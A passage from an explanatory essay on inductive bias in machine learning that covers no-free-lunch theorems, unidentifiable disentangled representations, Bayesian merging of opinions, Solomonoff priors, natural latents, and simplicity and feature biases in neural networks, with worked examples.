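A learner that expected only one of them to be tasty would get the same four scores in a different order. The calculation works for any six kinds and any results of tasting them, so every learner also averages one half over all 256 possible worlds. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Engineers often choose between methods by cross-validation, in which they test each method on data held back from training and keep the one that makes the fewest errors. By Wolpert's reasoning, keeping the one that makes the most errors would be equally justified.

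### Averaging over every possible world

The averages give each possible world the same weight, which is a very strong assumption even though it may look like no assumption at all. In the oatmeal example, it means that an untried kind has a one-half probability of being tasty before the learner has eaten anything, and the same probability after six bad bowls. Rao and colleagues argued in 1995 that a universe with this property is random by definition and that nobody could learn anything in it. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz adds that anyone who accepts the equal weighting is certain in advance that the world is irregular. If they are right, the theorem shows only that all learning methods are equally good where learning is impossible.

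Wolpert wrote that real problems are unevenly distributed, and that this is why some methods tend to beat others in practice. He asked whether anyone could justify a method formally without making assumptions about the world. He also defended weighting all possible worlds equally, arguing that among all the possible weightings, as many favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this raises the same problem again, since we can ask why all the weightings should count equally. Wolpert placed the burden of proof on anyone who uses a particular algorithm, but they place it on him because his conclusion depends on an equal weighting that he has not justified.

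Their criticism refutes the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but they defend a weaker result that needs no weighting. For any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In the table, when both bowls are tasty, the learner that expects two bad ones is wrong about both and its rival is right about both. A standard textbook version of the theorem holds even when performance is also measured on cases the learner has already seen. If the sample covers no more than half of the possible cases, every algorithm faces some task on which its expected error exceeds a quarter, although another algorithm would make no errors on that task.

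Sterkenburg and Grünwald then point out that many standard algorithms need a model as well as data. A model is the set of hypotheses that the user is willing to consider. Suppose we tell the oatmeal learner that tastiness depends on at most one of the three features. The six bowls were all bad, and they included hot and cold ones, bright and dull ones, and ones with each kind of smell. No single feature can therefore make a bowl tasty, so the learner can conclude that the last two kinds are bad as well. This conclusion is certain if the model is right. But if only bowls that are both hot and bright are tasty, the learner will be wrong about both kinds, and its model doesn't contain the true hypothesis.

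On this view, we can justify an algorithm by proving that it makes good use of whatever model it receives, which is a reason to prefer cross-validation to its reverse. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) adds that no similar justification for the model itself holds in every situation, so the bias remains, but the user now has to state it openly.

### Equivalent codes for the same world

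Once a learner has tried all eight kinds of oatmeal, there is nothing left for a bias to decide. But even unlimited data may still not determine how a learner represents what it has met. Computer scientists discovered this while trying to build disentangled representations, which give each independent cause in the world its own variable. For example, if the brightness of the lamp and the size of the ball vary independently in photographs of a ball, a disentangled code would have one number that changed only with the brightness and another that changed only with the size. Many researchers hoped that networks could find such codes by unsupervised learning, in which the learner gets the photographs but no labels.

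Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general without biases. Two causes are enough to see why. Let z₁ be the brightness of the lamp and z₂ the size of the ball, measured from their averages in suitable units. Assume that they are independent and that each follows the bell-shaped normal distribution with variance 1. Their joint density is

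p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

The density depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre, so a plot of many photographs forms a round cloud. Turning a round cloud doesn't change its shape. A learner could therefore use two new variables whose axes lie at 45 degrees to the old ones:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent, and each is normal with variance 1. The learner can recover the brightness as (u + v)/√2 and the size as (u − v)/√2, so it can produce exactly the same photographs with the same frequencies. But if someone turns up the lamp by one unit, u and v both rise by about 0.71, because each mixes brightness with size. Any other angle would work as well, so there are infinitely many such codes, and no number of photographs can provide evidence for one over another.

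The theorem covers two or more independent causes, provided that each varies continuously. The proof replaces each value of a cause with the proportion of that cause's values that lie below it, which gives a scale from 0 to 1, and then converts this scale to a normal distribution. It rotates the resulting round cloud of points so that every variable mixes with every other, then reverses the two conversions. The new variables have the same distribution as the original causes, but changing any one cause changes every new variable.

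For some purposes the rotated code is as good as the original. A probe could read the brightness from either, and if we compare learners by their patterns of similarity, the two codes match, because rotation leaves the distances between points unchanged. Other changes preserve the round cloud but alter distances. For example, we could divide the cloud into thin rings around its centre and turn each ring by a different angle. Suppose two photographs lie in the same direction from the centre, at distances 1 and 2. If the inner ring stays still and the outer ring turns through 180 degrees, the distance between the photographs grows from 1 to 3. A sufficiently flexible learner could still produce the right photographs from this twisted code, so the photographs alone don't determine the pattern of similarities either.

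Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentangling requires biases on both the models and the data. The learner needs a bias that picks out one of the equivalent codes, and the data must come from a world where that code matches the real causes. A learner biased toward u and v would also settle on one code, but that code would not separate the lamp from the ball.

The theorem leaves open whether the biases of ordinary networks happen to suit ordinary images, so the team also ran a large experiment. They trained more than 12,000 networks, all with the same architecture, on seven sets of images, including cars, toys and simple shapes. They compared six training methods designed to encourage disentangling, each at six strengths, and repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices made during training. Because the team knew the true causes behind each image, they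 could score how well each network had separated those causes.

The training method explained 37% of the variation in the scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. In many cases a lucky run with a poor setting beat an unlucky run with a good one. The team also could not find a reliable way to recognize the good runs without using the true causes. Settings that scored best on one set of images did at least as well on a different set as a randomly chosen network in about 59% of trials. This fell to about 55% when the team also changed the measure of disentangling.

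These results are consistent with the theorem but don't follow from it. The seed can also affect how well training works, so some of the variation in scores may come from differences in how well the networks fit the images. The images were also much simpler than most of what animals experience or modern networks are trained on. Still, the experiment showed that networks with the same data, architecture and objective could differ greatly in how they divided the images into variables when only the random seed differed. By Mitchell's definition, the seed acts as an unintended bias whenever it determines which of several equally good codes a network learns.

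Locatello and colleagues suggest giving learners more than separate images, such as a few labels, information about which images share a cause, events shown in order, or the chance to interact with the objects. Under suitable conditions, these additions can make the hidden variables identifiable. For example, someone who can turn up the lamp and watch what changes has evidence that a collection of photographs doesn't provide.

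### How much bias is enough

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that one general bias towards simplicity can work for a great many kinds of problem. People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason to design a special learner for each kind. Goldblum and colleagues measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that produces a given output. Almost every possible dataset is complex by this measure. Among all strings of 0s and 1s of a given length, fewer than one in 500,000 can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string.

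Real datasets are very different from those the equal weighting in Wolpert's theorem would typically produce. If a trained network predicts a dataset's labels well, a computer can store the labels by storing the network and adding extra bits only where its predictions are uncertain or wrong. Goldblum and colleagues found that this saved a great deal of space on most of the tables and image collections they tried, even after counting the size of the network. Such savings would be extraordinarily unlikely if the labels came from that weighting.

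They also tested whether a specialized learner could succeed outside its specialty. Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions suited to pictures. The team turned each row of data from tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks into a small image, with one pixel for each column, and trained convolutional networks on these images. Neighbouring pixels had no special connection, so the assumptions about pictures were no help, but the networks still performed well. The team also calculated an upper limit on the networks' errors from how far the trained networks could be compressed, and this limit came close to the actual errors. They attribute the success to a general preference for simple solutions, which they also found in untrained language models.

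A learner can prefer some hypotheses without ruling out others. Goldblum and colleagues fitted curves to points using a high-degree polynomial, which can take very complicated shapes, but added a penalty that grew with the square of each term's degree. The method did at least as well as a simple curve when there were few points, and at least as well as a flexible one when there were many. The oatmeal learner could never discover that bowls must be both hot and bright, because it considered only one feature at a time. If it had merely preferred single-feature hypotheses, it could have discovered this after a few good bowls.

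Goldblum and colleagues may overstate how simple the world is, because researchers mostly collect and share datasets from which somebody expected a machine to learn something. Those datasets aren't a fair sample of the problems a learner could face. The choice of programming language is a smaller worry. Translating a program from one language to another adds at most a fixed length, which hardly matters for a large dataset but could easily decide between two hypotheses as close as green and grue.

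Sterkenburg and Grünwald find it implausible that machine learning relies on one general assumption about the world. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of a logical error. Every inference from past to future needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. A doctor and a geologist can each rely on what they know about their own subject. Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that a shared bias works on many real problems. This conflicts with Sterkenburg and Grünwald's view less than it seems to, because the two answer different questions. Evidence from past datasets can't settle Hume's question of why the bias should go on working, since any such argument is itself an induction. But a bias can still lead a learner to good representations even if nobody has justified it.

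How strong a bias has to be depends on what the data leave open. Suppose that a learner starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the hypotheses it considers. Bayes's rule gives the odds between two hypotheses after it has seen the data:

new odds = prior odds × (probability of the data on the first hypothesis ÷ probability of the data on the second).

If the first hypothesis makes each observation twice as probable as the second does, ten observations multiply the odds in its favour by 1,024, so the evidence will soon outweigh even a strong initial preference for the second. If both make every observation equally probable, the odds never change. A learner that begins with odds of 3 to 2 in favour of green over grue will still have them on the last day of 2035. In such a tie, even a slight bias decides which hypothesis the learner prefers, and two learners with opposite biases will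 not come to agree however much evidence they share.

The choice between the original and rotated codes for the ball is also a tie. A bias towards short programs might break it in favour of the original, since a program that starts from u and v has to unmix them before drawing the picture. But the networks that Locatello and colleagues trained did not reliably settle such choices, even with objectives designed for the purpose. The general bias that lets a network predict airline delays may therefore be too weak, or of the wrong kind, to determine which variables a network uses to represent its input.

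## When enough shared experience makes different learners agree

A prior permanently settles the choice between two hypotheses only if both make every observation equally probable. Otherwise evidence accumulates, and learners who start with very different priors can come to nearly agree. This is the best theoretical support for the view James attributed to Spencer, that enough shared experience would give all minds the same constitution. The support is strong for learners' predictions but weaker for the representations behind them.

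### Two learners and one coin

Suppose that two learners are estimating how often a bent coin lands heads. Each has a prior over the possible answers, from 0 to 1. Both priors are Beta distributions, a family with two parameters, α and β, that act like counts of imaginary heads and tails. After h heads in n tosses, a learner with the prior Beta(α, β) estimates the probability of heads on the next toss as

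(α + h) / (α + β + n).

The first learner's prior, Beta(1, 1), gives equal weight to every possible probability of heads. The second learner's prior, Beta(20, 2), strongly favours heads. The table shows their estimates if 30% of the tosses land heads.

| Tosses | Heads | First learner | Second learner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
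| 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

After ten tosses, the second learner's 22 imaginary tosses still outweigh the real ones, but after a thousand they hardly matter. From then on, the gap between the two estimates shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and both approach the coin's actual frequency, much as we would expect from Spencer's law.

### When opinions merge

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result, which covers almost any sequence of observations. Let P and Q be two learners' priors over whole endless sequences, and let Pₙ and Qₙ be their probabilities after both have seen the same n observations. We can measure their disagreement by the largest difference between their probabilities for any event A, however far in the future:

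dₙ = the largest value of |Pₙ(A) − Qₙ(A)|.

If dₙ is 0, the two learners agree about everything, and if it is 1, there is something that one is sure will happen and the other is sure will not. The theorem's main condition is that any event with zero probability under Q also has zero probability under P. Under P, dₙ then shrinks to 0 with probability 1. If the two learners give zero probability to exactly the same events, both give probability 1 from the start to their opinions merging.

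QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem by following the ratio between the probabilities that the two learners gave to the data so far. Under the condition, this ratio settles to a positive number. If one learner still thought some future event much more probable than the other did, finding out whether it happened would move the ratio again, so no such events can remain once the ratio has settled.

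Merging can be slow, because dₙ covers the distant future as well as the next toss. After 1,000 tosses, the two learners in the table nearly agree about the next one. But the first thinks there is about a one-third chance that the coin's long-run frequency of heads is above 0.307, while the second puts that chance at about two thirds. They would need more than a million tosses before dₙ fell to 0.01. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins and two learners with the priors Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1), and found that dₙ still averaged 0.30 after 2,000 tosses.

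The condition fails if one learner is certain that the coin's frequency is 0.30 and the other is certain that it is 0.75, since neither will ever learn anything. Two priors discussed in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) show that it can also fail for learners who seem open-minded. Suppose that one learner spreads its prior evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens, from 0 to 1. Each exact proportion, including 1, then has probability zero, so the learner is certain that not all ravens are black. A second learner gives half its prior to the hypothesis that all ravens are black and spreads the other half evenly. After seeing 100 ravens, all black, the second learner is 99% sure of this hypothesis, while the first still gives it probability zero. Both think the next raven is at least 99% likely to be black, yet dₙ has risen from 0.5 to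 0.99.

The philosophers Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved a general law for such cases in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. If both learners can learn from the same evidence, P must be certain that dₙ, the distance between their opinions, will go either to 0 or to 1. Before seeing any ravens, the second learner gives each outcome a probability of one half. A single white raven would make the two learners' opinions identical, but an endless run of black ones would drive them as far apart as possible.

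Nielsen and Stewart deny that rational learners must satisfy the Blackwell–Dubins condition, which they say assumes a great deal of agreement from the start. They also show that shared evidence can push rational learners apart in the short run. In one example, two polling experts give a party probabilities of 5/12 and 7/12 of winning an election. After both learn who won each party's primary, their probabilities move to 1/3 and 2/3, because the first expert thinks the party has chosen its weaker candidate and the second thinks it has chosen its stronger one. A defender of Spencer can reply that the theorem concerns the long run, but this doesn't answer the objection to its condition, because experience still brings learners together only within the range of possibilities they already take seriously.

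### A prior that rules out no computable pattern

One response is to look for a prior that takes every pattern seriously. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed one that covers every pattern a computer can produce. Imagine writing a learner's experience as a string of 0s and 1s, and feeding a computer random bits as its program. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x:

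λ(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over the programs p that make the computer print x first, leaving out any program that merely adds bits to a shorter one on the list. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so strings with short programs are more probable. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros for ever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. After ten zeros, Solomonoff's learner will therefore tend to expect another. It can also come to believe that all ravens are black, since an endless run of the same symbol has a short program and so a positive prior probability.

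The length of a program depends on the language, as the comparison of green and grue showed. However, a change of language can alter the prior only by a limited factor. Suppose that 100 bits are enough to tell computer A how to run programs written for computer B. Putting those bits in front of any program for B turns it into a program for A, so

λ_A(x) ≥ 2⁻¹⁰⁰ · λ_B(x)

for every string x, as *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains in general terms. A therefore never rules out anything that B allows, and a translation in the other direction gives the reverse. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem then applies, once we adjust the priors slightly so that their probabilities add up properly. Learners who use different languages can expect to merge.

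If each observation is twice as probable on one hypothesis as on another, 100 observations can overcome a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If each is only 1% more probable, the learner needs about 7,000. But the constant can be as large as we like, and for any finite run of zeros, there is a language whose prior makes a 1 the likely next symbol. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) adds that the theorem behind the constant gives no rate of convergence.

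A uniquely natural language would remove the problem, but nobody has found one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes an attempt by Müller, who supposed that computers imitate one another at random, with shorter translations more likely, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over computers, but no such distribution exists. Allowing only languages with short translations into some reference language still requires choosing the reference language. A bad choice can be especially harmful for a learner that acts. If its prior makes it nearly certain that opening a door leads to disaster, it will never open the door and never get the evidence that would correct the prior. The merging results don't cover this case, because they assume that both learners receive the same data, whatever they believe.

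Neth also points out that no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, so any real learner must use an approximation, and the guarantee of merging doesn't extend to approximations. His argument relies on a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any learner that predicts a sequence of two symbols using probabilities a computer can calculate, a computer can also generate a sequence in which the next symbol is always the one the learner considers less likely. The learner never gives the next symbol a probability above one half, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. Another learner may well give the same sequence a positive probability, and the two could then disagree for ever.

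We could allow only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but then none of the learners could ever discover those patterns. Neth's argument shows that computable learners have no general guarantee of agreement, but it doesn't show that the sequences on which they would disagree are common in the world. Putnam's construction produces a sequence designed to defeat one particular learner.

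### The same predictions from different causes

All of these results concern events that learners can observe. Learners also form opinions about hidden causes, and these opinions may not merge even when the learners' predictions do. For example, a camera pointed at a sheet of paper registers only the product ab, where a is the amount of light falling on the paper and b is the share of it that the paper reflects. A reading of 30 fits grey paper in bright light (a = 100, b = 0.3) and white paper in dim light (a = 40, b = 0.75) equally well.

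By Bayes's rule, a learner's new probability for any pair of values is proportional to

p(a, b) × p(data | ab).

The second factor is the same for both explanations because they have the same product. A learner that begins with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the grey paper will still have those odds after a million readings, and another can begin and end with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the white paper. The readings make both learners more confident that the product is 30, and they come to make the same predictions about the camera while still representing the paper differently.

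This doesn't contradict the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, because no event that the camera could register depends on how the product divides into a and b. The rotated code for the lamp and the ball was possible for the same kind of reason. Spencer's defender can no longer argue that more time would help, because only a different kind of experience would, such as a separate reading of the light falling on the paper.

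### Codes that match up to a linear map

For some neural networks, the predictions do nearly fix the representation. Many networks assign a vector f(x) to each input x and a vector g(y) to each possible answer y. The input might be a photograph and the answers its possible labels, or the input might be a passage of text and the answers the possible next words. The network gives answer y the probability

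p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Doubling every f and halving every g leaves the predictions unchanged. More generally, we can apply any invertible linear map to f, meaning any combination of rotating, stretching and shearing that we can undo, provided that we make the opposite change to g.

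Roeder and colleagues proved that, under a fairly mild condition, no other change to f leaves all the predictions the same. Beatrix Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate the theorem, and the main idea fits in one line. For a fixed reference answer y₀,

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

If f(x) has M entries, then M suitable answers give M linear equations, which are enough to solve for f(x). Two networks with identical predictions have the same left-hand sides, so a single linear map must turn one network's vectors into the other's for every input. This requires the vectors for inputs and answers to vary in all M directions, so there must be more than M possible answers. The language model GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and its vectors have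 far fewer entries.

This theorem can determine more about a representation than the photographs of the lamp and the ball did, because it assumes that a network computes its answers from f(x) by a simple formula. The learner in the earlier example could turn its code back into a picture by any method. Even so, a linear map preserves only some of what we might mean by a representation. Any feature that a linear probe can read from one network, a linear probe can also read from the other, but the pattern of similarities between inputs can change. For example, if three inputs have the vectors (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), the first is closest to the third. Stretching the second axis by a factor of ten makes the first closest to the second.

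The theorem also requires the predictions to be exactly equal, which two separately trained networks never achieve. Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly equal predictions are not enough. Their measure of the difference was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / p′(y)),

averaged over inputs. They placed the answer vectors at a distance ρ from the centre and put each input nearest to the vector for its correct answer. They then built a second network by rearranging the answers, so that answers with neighbouring vectors in one network had distant vectors in the other, and moved the inputs to match. As ρ increased from 3 to 18, the divergence between the two networks fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. A score of how well a linear map could match their representations stayed at or below 0.001, where a perfect match would score 1.

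The construction works because the divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely answers. Suppose one network gives the label "horse" a probability of e⁻¹⁰ for a photograph of a truck, and the other gives it e⁻²⁰. Both probabilities are tiny, so the difference adds less than 0.0005 to the divergence. But their logarithms differ by 10, and the equations for f(x) use the logarithms. So when every input has one correct answer, two networks can come as close as we like to the best possible score, the maximum likelihood, while their representations remain far from any linear match.

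Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in practice when they repeatedly trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories, with only two numbers in each vector. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two networks performed almost equally well, but a linear map matched their representations poorly, with a score of 0.55. Their predictions also differed substantially, with a divergence above 1.1, so the experiment shows that equally good networks can organize their categories differently, but not that networks with nearly identical predictions do so after ordinary training. Some of the rearrangement may also be due to crowding, because two numbers leave little room for ten categories.

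The team restored a guarantee with a new measure of the difference between predictions, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities and so is sensitive to unlikely answers. If two networks are close enough on this measure, their representations must be similar up to a linear map. In a simple task of sorting points by their direction from the centre, wider networks tended to be closer on the new measure and to have more similar representations. Width is a property of the learner, so this agreement came partly from an inductive bias rather than from the data alone.

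### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for latents, or hidden variables, that two learners must have in common whatever else differs in their models. They start from Quine's observation that two models can make exactly the same predictions with very different internal structures. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of everything they might observe in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent in their own model. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses.

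She can be sure of this if and only if her latent meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the latent, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is a good approximate example. Two well-separated regions of the gas have the same temperature, and we can find it by carefully measuring either region. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region from the exact motions of those in the other.

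Bob's latent accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice can read her latent from either part, so it belongs to what they have in common, and Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ accounts for anything it shares with X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so X₁ must determine her latent. The same argument applies to X₂, so each part must determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

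The result also holds approximately, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias tossed in two batches of 1,000. The side that comes up more often is almost always the same in both batches. On average, seeing one batch leaves about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem implies that any latent that fully explains the connection between the batches leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

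In the camera example, let X₁ and X₂ be two long series of slightly noisy readings from the same paper in the same light. The product ab explains everything the two series have in common, and it can be estimated almost exactly from either one. It is therefore an approximate natural latent, and Alice can be confident that Bob's model contains it. But a alone can't be worked out from either series, so she has no such guarantee about how bright Bob thinks the light is.

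Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a much bolder claim about the world. It holds that nature is full of summaries like temperature, and that a wide variety of minds will come to use roughly the same ones. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition, rather than a theorem, for why this would happen. A natural latent is the smallest variable that fully explains the connection between two parts of the world, so a learner with limited capacity will tend to use it. As evidence of convergence, they mention that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that neural networks contain many features people can interpret. Both facts fit the hypothesis, but babies share human biology with the people who teach them, and networks learn from data that people produced.

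The theorem doesn't show how often natural latents exist. If two sisters' heights are correlated entirely because of their parents' heights, there is no natural latent, because one sister's height isn't enough to work out the parents' heights or anything else that would explain the correlation. Even temperature is a natural latent only if the gas is divided suitably. A region of three molecules is too small to reveal the temperature, and molecules in touching regions affect one another directly. The theorem applies only if Alice and Bob divide the world in the same way, and learners with different senses may divide it differently.

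A guarantee that Bob's latent determines Alice's can also be weak. If Bob's latent is a complete record of the molecules in one region, it determines the temperature, but he may never have calculated the temperature, and his behaviour may not depend on it. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same two parts, each latent determines the other. Bob might still label temperatures with arbitrary code numbers, so that 20 and 21 degrees are close together for Alice and far apart for him. The theorem guarantees that their latents carry the same information, but not that Alice and Bob treat the same temperatures as similar or use the information in the same way.

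The guarantee also depends on Alice and Bob making the same predictions. A custodian in James's Vatican might expect two statues by one sculptor to have similar drapery. A dog that has never attended to drapery has no such expectation, so the theorem gives the custodian no reason to think the dog has any concept of a sculptor's style.

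## Built-in preferences of neural networks

When several representations fit a learner's data equally well, something in the learner must determine which one it forms. In an artificial neural network, three main features could determine this. The architecture is the arrangement of units and the calculation each unit performs. The starting weights are the initial values of the adjustable numbers on the connections between units, which engineers usually draw at random. The training algorithm is the rule for changing those weights in response to errors.

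### One equation with many solutions

Each of these can affect even a very small learner. Suppose that a learner multiplies two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Its only training example has the inputs 1 and 2 and the correct answer 5, so the weights fit the data perfectly whenever

w₁ + 2·w₂ = 5.

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, and on a graph they form a straight line. Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, looks for a solution by changing the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the error is e = w₁ + 2·w₂ − 5 and the quantity to reduce is ½e², each step replaces

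w₁ with w₁ − η·e, and w₂ with w₂ − 2η·e,

where η sets the size of the steps. From the starting weights (0, 0), the error is −5, so a learner with η = 0.1 moves first to (0.5, 1). The error then halves with each step, and the weights pass through (0.75, 1.5) on their way to (1, 2). A learner that starts from (5, 0) has no error to reduce, so it never moves.

Every step changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁, so 2·w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value however many times the example is repeated. Gradient descent therefore ends at the point on the line nearest to where it began. If it starts from (0, 0), that point is the solution with the smallest weights.

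A different training algorithm can reach a different solution from the same start. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, scales each weight's steps according to the size of its recent gradients. In this example it moves both weights by the same amount, so from (0, 0) it ends at about (1.67, 1.67).

We can also keep gradient descent and change the architecture. Suppose each input is multiplied twice by its own adjustable number, so that w₁ = a² and w₂ = b², and gradient descent adjusts a and b. Each number now grows at a rate proportional to its size, and b grows faster because its input is larger. If both start at 0.01 and the steps are small, b's early lead keeps growing, and the learner comes to rely almost entirely on the second input. All the solutions fit the training example but give different answers for the new inputs 2 and 1.

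| Starting weights | Method | Final weights | Answer for the inputs 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 4 |
| (5, 0) | Gradient descent | (5, 0) | 10 |
| (0, 0) | Adam | (1.67, 1.67) | 5 |
| (0.0001, 0.0001) | Gradient descent on a and b | (0.02, 2.49) | 2.5 |

### Simplicity bias

Large networks often have far more weights than training examples, so very many solutions fit the data. Most of them would do no better than guessing on new examples, yet trained networks usually do much better. One explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency to compute simple functions rather than complex ones that fit equally well.

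Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured this bias using functions that take seven binary digits and return a 0 or a 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so we can write each function as a string of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such strings. The team measured a function's complexity, K, by how well a standard compression method could shorten its string. They then gave a network random weights 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function f fell roughly as

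P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f)).

The bias has to be this strong because complex functions are so numerous. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions, while the bias halves the probability of each one. The two effects cancel, so every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If a function's probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), where K is its complexity in bits, functions with a complexity of 100 bits would together be about a million times more probable than those with a complexity near zero.

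Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, which has this effect in networks whose units have a smooth, S-shaped response. They trained networks with narrow and wide ranges on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random would do no better than chance on the test half. The networks with the narrow range made far fewer errors than those with the wide range when the correct function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. With the wide range, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average one, but this strong bias was not enough to offset the number of complex functions.

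Mingard and colleagues also estimated how much of the preference came from training. They used Bayes's rule to combine the probabilities from untrained networks with the training data, and the result closely matched the range of functions that trained networks computed. In this small system, most of the preference came from the architecture and the spread of the starting weights, and training mostly found functions that were already likely. They accept that the training algorithm can add useful biases, particularly in large networks.

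They found a similar pattern with handwritten digits and small photographs. Networks with a wider range of starting weights or more layers made more errors on new images. The advantage of the narrow range shrank when they corrupted a quarter or half of the training labels for the digits, which made the function the networks had to learn more complex. Images allow far too many possible functions to estimate their probabilities, so the argument here rests on the resemblance to the smaller system.

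Mingard and colleagues changed the bias deliberately, so their experiment is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success. It isn't conclusive, because widening the range of weights also changes other things, such as how sharply a network's output responds to small changes in its input. The measure of complexity also depends on the order in which the 128 inputs are listed, although other measures gave similar results. The bias helps only if the correct functions tend to be simple, since under the no-free-lunch theorems no bias gives an advantage averaged over all possible functions.

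### Why easy features dominate

Simplicity bias concerns which function a network computes, but a network may also represent one feature of its input much more strongly than another that it computes equally well. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two features of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The features were independent and each had its own output, so they mattered equally to the task. By the end of training, the networks reported both perfectly on new strings.

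To measure how strongly a network represents a feature, the team predicted the network's internal vectors from the feature's value alone and calculated

R² = 1 − (variation left over ÷ total variation).

In an example from *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variation in the layer just before the outputs, and the hard feature explained about 5%. Researchers often plot a network's vectors along the two directions in which they vary most. Here, that plot shows two clusters that correspond to the easy feature and almost no sign of the hard one.

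Part of the reason is that the network learns the easy feature first. The team could decode it with at least 98% accuracy even from untrained networks. Its share of the variation kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. To separate the effect of learning order from that of difficulty, the team trained other networks on the hard feature alone until they had mastered it, and only then added the easy one. The gap was smaller in these networks, but it remained.

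The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. For example, it can work out whether exactly one of X and Y is true by checking that at least one is true and that they are not both true. It can also check for X without Y and for Y without X. These methods use different intermediate steps, so they spread the variation over different patterns of activity. When the team trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its four digits as part of it, the gap disappeared.

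The order in which a network learns features matters for Spencer's law, which depends on how often things occur together. Two networks can receive the same examples equally often, learn the same task and behave in the same way, yet represent the task's features differently because they learned them in a different order.

Frequency also affects how much variation a feature explains. A feature present in 10% of the strings explained less than an equally difficult one present in half of them, although the networks output both with perfect accuracy. Some of this difference comes from the measure itself. If each feature shifts the network's vector by the same distance d, the common feature produces variation of 0.5 × 0.5 × d² = 0.25d², and the rare one 0.1 × 0.9 × d² = 0.09d².

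Architecture can reverse the preference for easy features. In one experiment, two kinds of image-recognition network learned to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. In both kinds, colour was the easiest feature to learn and shape the hardest. Plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, but residual networks, which have extra connections that let signals skip layers, represented shape most strongly. But when the images contained three objects and the networks had to compare some of them, both kinds favoured colour and texture over shape.

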